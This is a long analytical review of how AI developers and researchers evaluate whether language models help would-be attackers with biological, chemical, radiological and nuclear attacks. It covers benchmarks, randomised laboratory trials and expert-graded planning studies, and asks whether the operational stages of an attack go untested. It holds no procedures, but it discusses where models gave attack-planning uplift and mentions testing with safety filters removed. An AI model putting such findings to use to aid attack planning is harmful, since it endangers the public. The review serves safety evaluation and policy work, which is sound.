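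The results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are also mainly about research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two team exercises on scientific problems. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, though no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the upper threshold but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put it above that threshold.

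Other chapters of these documents do cover operational ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of how well the model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of the model with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Running a covert operation is partly a general skill, so this result may be relevant to biology too. But the card presents influence campaigns as a separate kind of risk, much as Ackerman and colleagues set aside their queries about terrorism in general.

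OpenAI's four tests for the High level all concern laboratory work. Google DeepMind's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro includes virology questions, which are laboratory evidence, but too little is public to tell whether the company also tests operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, lists a trial with human participants for Anthropic and none for the other six, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI had run a planning study in 2024, so the list presumably covers only more recent models.

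Governments publish even less. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate specialised biology software, which is laboratory work or close to it. The institute also shares findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, and may well test operational stages without announcing it. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), took part in red-teaming Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. There are good security reasons for this secrecy, but it means that claims about "current evaluations" cover only the published ones.

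A reporting standard could make it easier to tell which stages an evaluation tests. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria in six categories for what a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological test. They argue that many reports give outsiders too little information to judge a test's quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on examples of the test material. Without examples, it is hard to tell which stage a question belongs to.

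The first version of STREAM applies only to benchmarks, but most of the published evidence on the operational stages comes from red-teaming and planning studies. A developer could therefore meet all 28 STREAM criteria and still disclose almost nothing about those stages.

| Evaluation | Stages | Main limit of the public record |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Laboratory | No human users |
| *ABC-Bench* | Laboratory | No human users |
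| BioBasicsBench | Laboratory | Not designed for biosecurity |
| Ackerman and colleagues' benchmark | Both | Few operational questions |
| OpenAI's four tests for the High level | Laboratory | No operational test among them |
| Anthropic's automated tests | Laboratory | No operational test among them |
| Anthropic's red-teaming | Both | No scores by stage |
| Google DeepMind's tests | Laboratory | Too thin to tell about operations |
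| Government tests | Laboratory, where public | Most findings stay private |
| RAND's, OpenAI's and Amazon's planning studies | Both | Written plans only |

### Trials with people in the laboratory

In late 2024 there was little good evidence even about laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) reviewed the existing research and found it immature, often speculative and not very transparent. It concluded that existing models did not appear to pose an immediate risk and that the field needed better methods. Researchers have since tried to provide them in several trials.

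The largest such study is by the research organisation Active Site. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

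Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This is no sign of a large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants can change a result like this. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

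The results for smaller steps are more favourable to the models. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to substantial help.

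Despite its length, the trial also leaves out every operational stage and much of what comes before production. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for reasons that such capable models helped so little. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task that involves making some choices on a computer before any bench work. They found that many participants had begun the bench work with choices that could not have worked. This adds to a common explanation, that laboratory work depends on practical skill a chatbot can't teach. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone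 into the laboratory with choices that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which raises the success rate for the bench work from 21% of the original 56 to 41%.

The second figure may be too high, because people who noticed that the advice was wrong were probably more careful in the laboratory too. Still, bad advice caused some failures that had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. But better answers don't always lead to better laboratory results, and nobody has repeated the trial with the newer models.

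In a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees without laboratory experience a harmless task with bacteria (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). The group with an AI model did slightly better, but a trial of ten people is too small for this to mean much.

### The same novices at a computer

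In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result when they tested people only on computer-based tasks. Ten people without a science background answered questions from several biology benchmarks, alternating between using AI models and using the internet alone. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, each in only one of the two conditions, with up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

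Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, and beat experts using only the internet on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% with AI, so they still got most answers wrong. The models alone often did better than the people using them.

Participants in Zhang's and Hong's studies used models of roughly the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. These models gave a fourfold gain on written problems but no clear gain in finishing the core laboratory work. Both studies concern the laboratory stages. If results transfer this poorly from written problems to laboratory work, there is little reason to expect either study to predict how much AI helps with concealment.

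All the benchmarks in Zhang's study were about biology or general academic knowledge. Trials with people don't always cost more than benchmarks, so cost may only partly explain why they are rare. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another well-known biology benchmark. But the trial took a team of four over a year, and the models were out of date by the time the results appeared.

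### Anthropic's acquisition trial

In Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude Opus 4, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. "Acquisition" seems to have a broader meaning here than in the schema. Each group had only eight to ten people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans against a list of key steps.

According to *Claude 4*, an online primer that summarises the system card, the internet-only group averaged 25% of the available marks and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the highest ratio it would accept under its existing safeguards, and decided that 2.53 was close enough to justify stronger ones.

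That was a sensible decision, but the ratio is much less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Each average had a margin of 13 points either way, so at the extremes the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). Whether the ratio reaches a limit also depends heavily on how well the comparison group does. If the internet group had scored 36%, the ratio would have stayed below 2.8 even if everyone else had written perfect plans.

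A plan that earns more marks is not necessarily workable either. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic's finding that red-teamers saw "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". Anthropic also said that both models it released at the time made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. The phrase "certain parts" suggests that Anthropic knows where the help was concentrated. Anthropic is probably right not to publish those details, for security reasons, but a broad split between laboratory and operational stages would reveal far less.

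Anthropic's later trials moved towards virology and trained scientists. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology trial instead of the earlier acquisition trial. PhD-level participants who used the model scored 1.97 times as high as those who didn't. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a virology trial and a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios for Claude Mythos Preview. Participants in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

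MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already assumes its strongest models help people with basic training, so its assessment now focuses on whether they can replace expert researchers. This shifts testing further towards scientific work. The lower threshold also covers deployment, but once a company assumes that a model has crossed it, the company has less reason to measure how much the model helps at that stage.

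### How much practical skill does an attacker need?

What evaluations test depends partly on an old dispute about tacit knowledge. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that the need for such knowledge, and for an organisation that can share it, helps explain why even state weapons programmes struggled. By that reasoning, a beginner with a chatbot should have far more trouble than a government with trained staff.

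Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier, even though written instructions can convey much of what a person needs. They also point to people who completed difficult technical projects without formal training.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that are not equally hard to learn. Basic manual techniques take days or weeks, following a procedure reliably takes weeks or months, and diagnosing an unfamiliar failure can take years. Schools and universities teach the basic skills to huge numbers of people. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think some kinds of misuse may not require it.

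Hong's trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. But very few people completed the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The evidence fits Jia's position best. "Tacit knowledge" is too broad to count as one barrier, and a beginner who can do each task separately may still be unable to carry out a whole project.

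Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument was also about groups, which people tend to overlook in the debate. A trial in which everyone works alone cannot measure whether AI helps with organisational problems such as keeping a team together, dividing the work and passing on what people have learned.

### The case that evaluations neglect operations

The argument starts from the fact that an attack has operational stages as well as laboratory ones. Not every operational task is essential, however. For example, an attacker who doesn't mind being caught afterwards has less need for an escape plan.

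It also has to be true that AI helps with these stages. The best public evidence that it does is praise from Anthropic's red-teamers. That is enough to justify a proper test, but it does not show uplift because there was no comparison group.

The claim about the tests themselves is better supported. Among the automated tests and laboratory trials described above, only Ackerman's benchmark has a substantial operational part. Red-teaming and planning studies cover more of the attack, but the red-teaming studies don't report results separately for each stage.

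Finally, the argument depends on laboratory results being a poor guide to operational help. If models improved at everything together, a virology score could replace separate tests of operational help. But reviews of Mythos 5.1 were better for planning than for technical detail, which suggests that these abilities don't always improve together. A developer that looked only at a weak laboratory result could miss that the model was already useful for other tasks.

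### The case for testing the laboratory first

Defenders of the current approach can accept most of this and still think evaluations should put laboratory work first, mainly because they see production as the bottleneck. If most would-be attackers fail at production, they have nothing to deploy, so help with later stages rarely matters. OpenAI chose its tests on much the same hypothesis. The low success rates in Hong's trial support it, at least for beginners working without guidance. But nobody has published comparable success rates for the other stages, so the claim that production is the hardest remains a judgement. Production may also become less of a bottleneck as models improve at laboratory work.

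Another reason is that laboratory skills are specific to biology, while planning, secrecy and logistics matter in almost any serious crime, and an attacker can learn about them from many sources. A biosecurity team is well placed to notice that a model has become better at virology, but has no special advantage in judging whether it gives good advice about avoiding the police. It is reasonable for biosecurity teams to focus on laboratory skills if someone else tests planning, secrecy and logistics. The influence campaign test in Anthropic's system card is a start, but it does not cover biological attacks.

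Laboratory results are also much easier to check than operational plans. In Hong's trial, instruments could establish whether a participant's cells were alive, and the assessors did not need to know who had grown them. Experts have to estimate whether an operational plan would work, and very few of them have seen a real attack. Laboratory results therefore deserve more trust, but that is a poor reason to leave out the other stages, since developers already rely on expert opinion for their most important decisions. Anthropic calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and supplements them with red-teaming.

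Benchmarks and laboratory trials leave most operational stages untested. Experts consider operations when red-teaming, but developers don't publish the findings for each stage. Private testing may fill some of the gap, but outsiders can't confirm this.

Better operational tests would not change how OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models are rated at the lower threshold, because both companies already treat those models as having crossed it. The lack of such tests matters more for a developer who concludes that a model needs no safeguards because it does badly on virology questions. It also matters at the upper threshold, where Anthropic's definition covers everything from designing a weapon to deploying it, but both of its automated tests concern the design of biological sequences.

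## What have studies of attack planning found?

Most public measurements of how AI affects the operational stages come from planning studies, in which experts grade written attack plans. OpenAI and the research institute RAND each published one in January 2024, and Amazon and Nemesys published a far larger one in July 2026. None confirmed a gain in biology, but all three could have missed one.

### RAND's teams

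*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a study in which researchers played attackers in teams of three. Twelve main teams worked on four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet and a language model, with a different model for each team. The paper does not name the models, which date from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

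Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws). Each expert first scored the plans alone. At a two-day meeting, the experts with the lowest and highest scores for a plan explained their reasons, and then everyone gave a final score. RAND combined the biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product, because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 therefore gets 2.2 instead of the ordinary average of 3.

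The internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time. No plan from any team counted as satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models of the time, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. By their own estimate, the study could detect a difference of about one point, and they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. The 95% confidence interval implied by their figures (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A large gain is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also thought that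 RAND had overstated its result, because the teams only wrote plans.

Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios, all with a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team was highly experienced with language models and got the best score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attribute that score to the team's careful reading rather than its skill with models. Its plan also did not go through the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a model. Only four teams were internet-only, so one unusually weak team could noticeably change the comparison.

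The models also refused many of the teams' questions, so the study measured the help available from models with safeguards. The result is now old, and in 2025 Brent and McKelvey, also writing for RAND, argued that newer models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

In the RAND study, teams with one of the models, which RAND calls LLM A, scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams on operational feasibility (p = 0.14) and 0.50 points lower on biological feasibility (p = 0.68). They matched or beat the internet-only team on operational feasibility in all four scenarios. Their combined score was only 0.12 points higher, so it doesn't show either difference.

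Mouton and colleagues are rightly cautious about this result. They compared two models with internet access alone on both biology and operations, and only LLM A's operations score was higher than that of the internet-only teams. Teams with the other model scored slightly lower on operations than the internet-only teams. It was also unclear from the chat logs whether LLM A had supplied the ideas behind the better plans. Still, the result was an early sign that help with operations might differ from help with biology.

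### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI tested 100 people who worked alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone did five tasks, one for each stage on OpenAI's list, in a session of up to five hours. The graders did not know who had used the model.

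On a 10-point scale, the experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness with GPT-4. The students gained 0.25 and 0.41. Nobody worked noticeably faster with the model or found the tasks easier.

The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and lost time to its refusals. The effect of expertise therefore can't be separated from the effect of the safeguards, and the study can't establish whether experts benefit more from AI than students do. OpenAI also warns that the gain in completeness may partly reflect how much people wrote down, since language models tend to give long answers.

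None of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 tests, so each result would need a p-value below 0.001. Without the correction, if GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

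OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Walsh reports that critics objected to the correction for this reason. They have a point, because a researcher who only wants to know whether GPT-4 improves accuracy overall needs one test, not 50. However, the researcher has to choose that test before seeing the results to avoid cherry-picking. OpenAI also says that standard statistical methods are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, while missing a real danger may be much worse in this field.

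OpenAI's test found no statistically significant uplift, but "no significant uplift" is a rather misleading description of the data, because accuracy rose with GPT-4 on almost all the tasks, for both experts and students. It seems more likely that GPT-4 helped a little than that it didn't help at all.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. This count is useful because an average can rise when very bad answers become slightly better, which would be little cause for concern. The number of high scorers rose on almost every task, but again the increases were not statistically significant.

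Walsh also criticises the marking. Someone who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones, so they could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. This makes sense as a measure of danger, since an early mistake can make the rest of a procedure useless. But it is a poor way to find out where a model helps, because the score doesn't reflect help with a late step if the person has already missed an earlier one.

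Meta ran a similar study for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two had six hours to write a plan, and experts in biology, chemistry and operations graded the plans. Meta judged the risk to be low.

### The Amazon and Nemesys study

Amazon began with a simpler test, reported in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). Nemesys gave Nova Premier 120 biology prompts, and three experts scored each response. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's threshold for biology. The test could not measure uplift because it had no human participants or comparison group.

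The 2026 study had both. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 took part. Each participant wrote a plan in one of four domains: chemical, biological, radiological (harm from radioactive material without a nuclear explosion) or nuclear. The researchers wanted people with a little relevant training because they reasoned that people with none could not act on the model's advice and that experts would not need it. In biology, for example, participants must have passed at least one college-level course but could not have finished a degree.

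Participants in each domain belonged to one of three groups:

- The control-only group wrote a plan in a six-hour session with an ordinary search engine.
- The treatment-only group wrote a plan in a six-hour session with the AI model.
- The crossover group wrote a plan with a search engine, then came back for a four-hour session to improve it with the model.

This design measures two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the gain from using the model to write a plan from the start. In biology, Gupta and colleagues measured it by comparing the 49 plans from the treatment-only group with 90 plans that people had written without the model. Revisionist uplift is the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan. They measured it by comparing 45 people's plans before and after revision. A model could be good at filling gaps in a plan but bad at producing a sound one from nothing, or the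 reverse.

Two panels of experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. At each stage, technical experts scored accuracy, completeness and the chance that the scientific work would succeed. Operational experts estimated the chances that security forces would stop the plot at that stage and that the non-scientific parts would succeed. Both panels also estimated how likely the whole plan was to deliver the weapon and to cause the intended harm. At least two experts from each panel graded every plan, and another joined if they disagreed widely.

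The graders had to judge each stage as if the earlier stages had gone well, so a bad production plan did not lower the score for deployment. Help with a late stage could therefore show up even when an early stage was hopeless. This avoids the problem that Walsh found in OpenAI's grading.

Some of the published totals don't match, though this doesn't change the results much. Gupta and colleagues give a total of 527, but their group sizes add up to 531, and they don't explain the difference. They also give a total of 67 experts but list 46 technical and 32 operational ones, which makes 78. Probably the same 11 people graded both radiological and nuclear plans, since they say these two panels largely overlapped. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, but puts the number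 of participants at nearly 800. That figure may include people whose plans were not usable.

### When does uplift count as material?

Gupta and colleagues set their rule for material uplift before the study. A measure, such as accuracy at one stage, shows material uplift if the difference is significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and the gain is at least 10% of the measure's range, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10 or ten percentage points for an estimated probability. The measure has to meet both conditions for generative uplift and again for revisionist uplift.

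Suppose plans written without the model average 4 out of 10 for accuracy at one stage, plans written with it from the start average 5.5, and people who revise their plans with it go from 4 to 4.7. The measure fails even if both gains are statistically significant, because the gain from revising is less than one point.

Amazon's minimum for a material gain would be 0.8 points on RAND's scale and 0.9 points on OpenAI's, which ran from 1 to 10. The 0.88-point operational gain with LLM A in RAND's study would have been large enough, while the experts' gain in accuracy in OpenAI's study just missed the minimum. Neither study found a statistically significant effect.

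The table below shows the results by domain. The last two columns give each panel's average estimate of the chance that a plan written or revised with the model would deliver the weapon. For the nuclear plans, the estimate is the chance of delivering nuclear material.

| Domain | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Chance of delivery, technical panel | Chance of delivery, operational panel |
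|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 23% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 25% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 25% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 14% |

Only the radiological domain met the rule. The gain was in the technical measures, for people who had the model from the start. Gupta and colleagues' rule requires both kinds of uplift, but they mention only generative uplift when they describe this result, so it is not clear how the domain passed. They call the radiological result slightly above the threshold and the model as a whole below it, but don't explain how they combined the four domains.

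The chemistry results are a reason not to judge a model by its answers. Experts rated 69% of the model's chemistry instruction as equal to an expert's or better, the highest share of any domain, but people who used the model did not write technically better plans. Some did improve the operational side of their plans when revising. Gupta and colleagues call this gain "operational revisionist uplift" but say elsewhere that it approached the threshold, so it presumably fell just short.

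Extra time may explain the gains from revising more simply than the model does. The crossover group had four more hours and a second look at their plans, and most people can improve a six-hour draft if they come back to it on another day. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the study cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of more time. This makes the chemistry result weak evidence that AI helps with operations. It is also a good reason to require generative uplift, since both groups had the same amount of time in that comparison.

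Before releasing the model widely, Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding training examples aimed at the kinds of help the study had identified and by updating its content filters. Krishna and colleagues also mention extra monitoring. Gupta and colleagues then retested the model and report that it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

This is how a safety test ought to work, but they give no figures for the second test. A small change can bring a result that was only slightly above a threshold below it. If a gain drops from 11 percentage points to 9, the model passes even though most of the uplift remains.

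### How much does the biology result rule out?

The rule was strict enough to miss real uplift in biology. Each biology plan received 29 kinds of score, five at each of five stages and four for the whole plan. If the correction covered all 29, a difference needed a p-value below about 0.0017. When comparing 49 plans with 90, a single test at that threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). Without the correction, the test has the same chance of detecting a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations. The measure also had to pass the revisionist test.

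Gupta and colleagues had good reason to be strict, since one passing measure is enough for a finding of material uplift, and with 29 measures, one could easily pass by chance. But this strictness also means that a model that helps a little at every stage may fail on every measure.

Some measures could not have met the rule's minimum gain of ten percentage points. The technical panel gave the model-assisted biology plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon, so the gain would have been only seven points even if the unassisted plans had scored zero. An increase from 1% to 7% would make success seven times as likely and still fall short of the minimum. Ten points is a sensible minimum for accuracy scores but a poor one for rare events, where a small absolute change can be a large relative one.

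The paper's recommendations also suggest that the model had some effect in biology, despite the finding of "no material uplift" there. Gupta and colleagues list questions for follow-up, including why the model improved the reliability of the scientific and operational aspects of chemical, biological and radiological attacks. They give the scientific question a low to medium priority and the operational one a low priority.

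The two panels also disagreed widely about biology. On average, the technical panel put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, and the operational panel at 19.6%. This disagreement affects a separate criterion, which compares the panels' estimates with the record of past plots. For biology, the thresholds were a 26% chance of delivering the weapon and a 4% chance of mass casualties. Gupta and colleagues used the lower of the two panels' estimates each time, so biology fell short of both thresholds. The operational panel's estimates would have put biology just below the delivery threshold, at 25%, and well above the casualty threshold.

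The lower estimate is probably the right one to use here. The operational panel thought mass casualties were nearly as likely as delivery, but past biological attacks give little support for that. Its members were experts in terrorism and security, so they may have assumed that the science would work. Still, both panels were estimating the same thing, and such a large difference shows how uncertain these grades are.

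All the grades are forecasts about plans that nobody will test, which Gupta and colleagues describe as an unavoidable limit. Blinding the experts prevents them from favouring one group, but it cannot correct a mistake they make about every plan. For example, if they all overrate detailed plans, a model that adds detail will seem more helpful than it is. To try to limit this, the graders were told not to penalise short notes that covered the necessary steps.

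Amazon's study gave participants the target and the agent, and RAND's scenarios specified the location and the population. The lack of uplift in these studies is therefore not evidence about whether AI helps with target selection.

Finally, the result depends on which model was tested. Gupta and colleagues do not name it, but Krishna and colleagues' report suggests it was Nova 2.0 Lite, which was well behind the strongest models of late 2026. On the VCT, a virology benchmark, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Safeguards may also have limited the model's help. Krishna and colleagues say that the results outside radiology confirm that Amazon's existing safety systems are effective, which would make sense only if those systems were running during the test. In that case, the study measured the help that ordinary users could get, and the model might help more without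 its safeguards.

The newer *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does not fill this gap. The AI company Reflection used a Nemesys grading scheme in a small planning study of its open model, Beam, and found no statistically significant uplift. But the comparison group used another open model rather than the internet alone, so the study cannot show how much Beam helps compared with a search engine.

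### What Amazon's paper gets wrong about earlier studies

Gupta and colleagues make their study sound more unusual than it is. They write that RAND tested GPT-4, but RAND deliberately kept its models anonymous, as they note in their own comparison table. They also write that OpenAI and Anthropic relied on qualitative judgments without control groups or randomisation. But OpenAI randomly assigned its 100 participants, half of them to an internet-only group, and ran statistical tests on the scores. The comparison table correctly lists this as a randomised trial. It also lists a controlled Anthropic trial from 2024, with 30 experts, which found no significant uplift. Meta's Llama 3 study is missing from the table.

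These mistakes don't affect Amazon's own data, but they could mislead anyone who uses the paper as a guide to the field into thinking that nobody had run a proper comparison before. The paper's real advances are the number of participants, the four domains and the separate measurement of generative and revisionist uplift.

Amazon also had an interest in the outcome. Walsh had warned that studies funded by AI companies would be suspected of a conflict of interest. People from Amazon and Nemesys wrote the paper, and *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) lists Nemesys among the outside firms that test Amazon's models. In the study's favour, Amazon published a result that counted against its own model.

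### Do models help more with operations than with science?

The studies do not show that language models give operational help without technical help. Two results hint at it, but the one for LLM A in RAND's study could easily be luck, and the one for the chemistry plans in Amazon's study could be the effect of extra time. The only result that passed a strict test was a technical one, in radiology. In biology, neither the technical nor the operational measures passed.

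There is better support for the claim that the model's effects on science and on operations can differ. Gupta and colleagues found that these effects often did not go together, and they recommend analysing them separately. A study cannot detect this difference if it reports only one overall grade or tests only laboratory work.

However, one of Amazon's operational measures has a confusing definition. Gupta and colleagues call it "evasion likelihood" but define it as the chance that security forces would stop the attacker, so it is unclear whether a higher score is good or bad for the attacker. The direction matters because the rule for material uplift is based on an increase. The instructions to graders follow the definition, and Gupta and colleagues may well have reversed the scores before analysing them, but they do not say so. This is unfortunate because it is the study's most direct measure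 of concealment and evasion.

Gupta and colleagues also think that technical uplift matters more for chemical and biological attacks, while operational uplift matters more for nuclear smuggling. If they are right, developers have some reason to concentrate on laboratory work when they test for biological risk. But this view rests on their judgement about where attackers are most likely to fail, which a planning study cannot confirm.

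## Do real cases show that planning help matters?

Planning studies end with experts estimating whether a plan would have worked, while a real attack has an outcome we can observe. Past attacks are therefore the obvious place to check whether poor planning holds attackers back and whether AI has begun to help them. But there are very few biological cases, and most of the AI cases involve people who were caught.

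### How rare biological attacks are

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) identifies 33 attacks in the database that used biological agents between 1970 and 2019, or about one in 6,000. These attacks killed nine people and injured 806. A food-poisoning attack in Oregon in 1984 caused 751 of the injuries.

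None of the 33 attacks killed a hundred people, but 33 attacks are too few to show that the risk of one doing so is small. If every attack had the same independent chance p of killing that many, the probability of seeing no such attack in 33 would be (1 − p)³³, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 9%. The record is therefore compatible with roughly one biological attack in twelve killing at least a hundred people. The evidence is weaker still because attacks in the same campaign, such as the anthrax letters of 2001, are not independent.

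The number of attacks is even less useful for finding the bottleneck. Suppose 100 groups set out to carry out a biological attack. In one scenario, five groups get through the laboratory stages and all five complete the operational stages. In another, 50 get through the laboratory stages but only five complete the operational ones. Both result in five attacks, but better operational planning would add none in the first scenario and could raise the total to as many as 50 in the second.

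To distinguish these scenarios, researchers would need to know how many groups tried and at what stage each one stopped. The database leaves out plots that never reached an attempt, and failed plotters rarely describe publicly what went wrong.

### What held earlier groups back

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is probably the most closely studied case. It had tens of thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and hundreds of millions of dollars. Its biological attacks failed, and its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and concluded that the cult's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programmes but distorted how the cult developed and assessed them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes a similar view of state programmes.

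The FBI concluded that a single US government biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters, so the attacker had no organisation to manage and far more scientific skill than most terrorists. The letters killed five people, while a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 in Orlando in 2016. That difference may help explain why so few attackers try biological weapons.

Detection has also stopped some plots. Authorities in Britain, Germany and India have arrested people suspected of trying to make ricin, a toxin, before anyone used it. But when police stop a plotter during production, we can't tell whether the plot would otherwise have succeeded.

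The review *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) concludes that the barriers to carrying out an attack have historically mattered most. Groups need resources, organisation and the ability to turn a plan into action, and a lack of weapons knowledge has rarely been their only limit. Some also don't want to kill indiscriminately, because they depend on local people for recruits and support.

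This is a reason to test more than laboratory skill. It is weaker evidence that planning help would matter, since a well-written plan may do little for a group whose members are afraid to give the leader bad news. Science and organisation are also hard to separate, because a badly run team tends to do bad science.

There is also no typical attacker whose limits evaluators could copy into a test. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that risk assessments often leave the assumed attacker unstated or describe attackers inconsistently. Zhang proposes specifying six attributes of the attacker before testing begins, including prior knowledge, money, organisational capacity and time horizon, which would give a rich cult and a lone expert very different profiles.

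### Violent offenders who used AI

No public case shows AI helping someone carry out a biological attack. The documented cases involve conventional violence, and until recently extremists mostly used AI for propaganda. The German broadcaster DW reported in July 2026 that the use of AI to plan and prepare attacks had risen notably in 2025.

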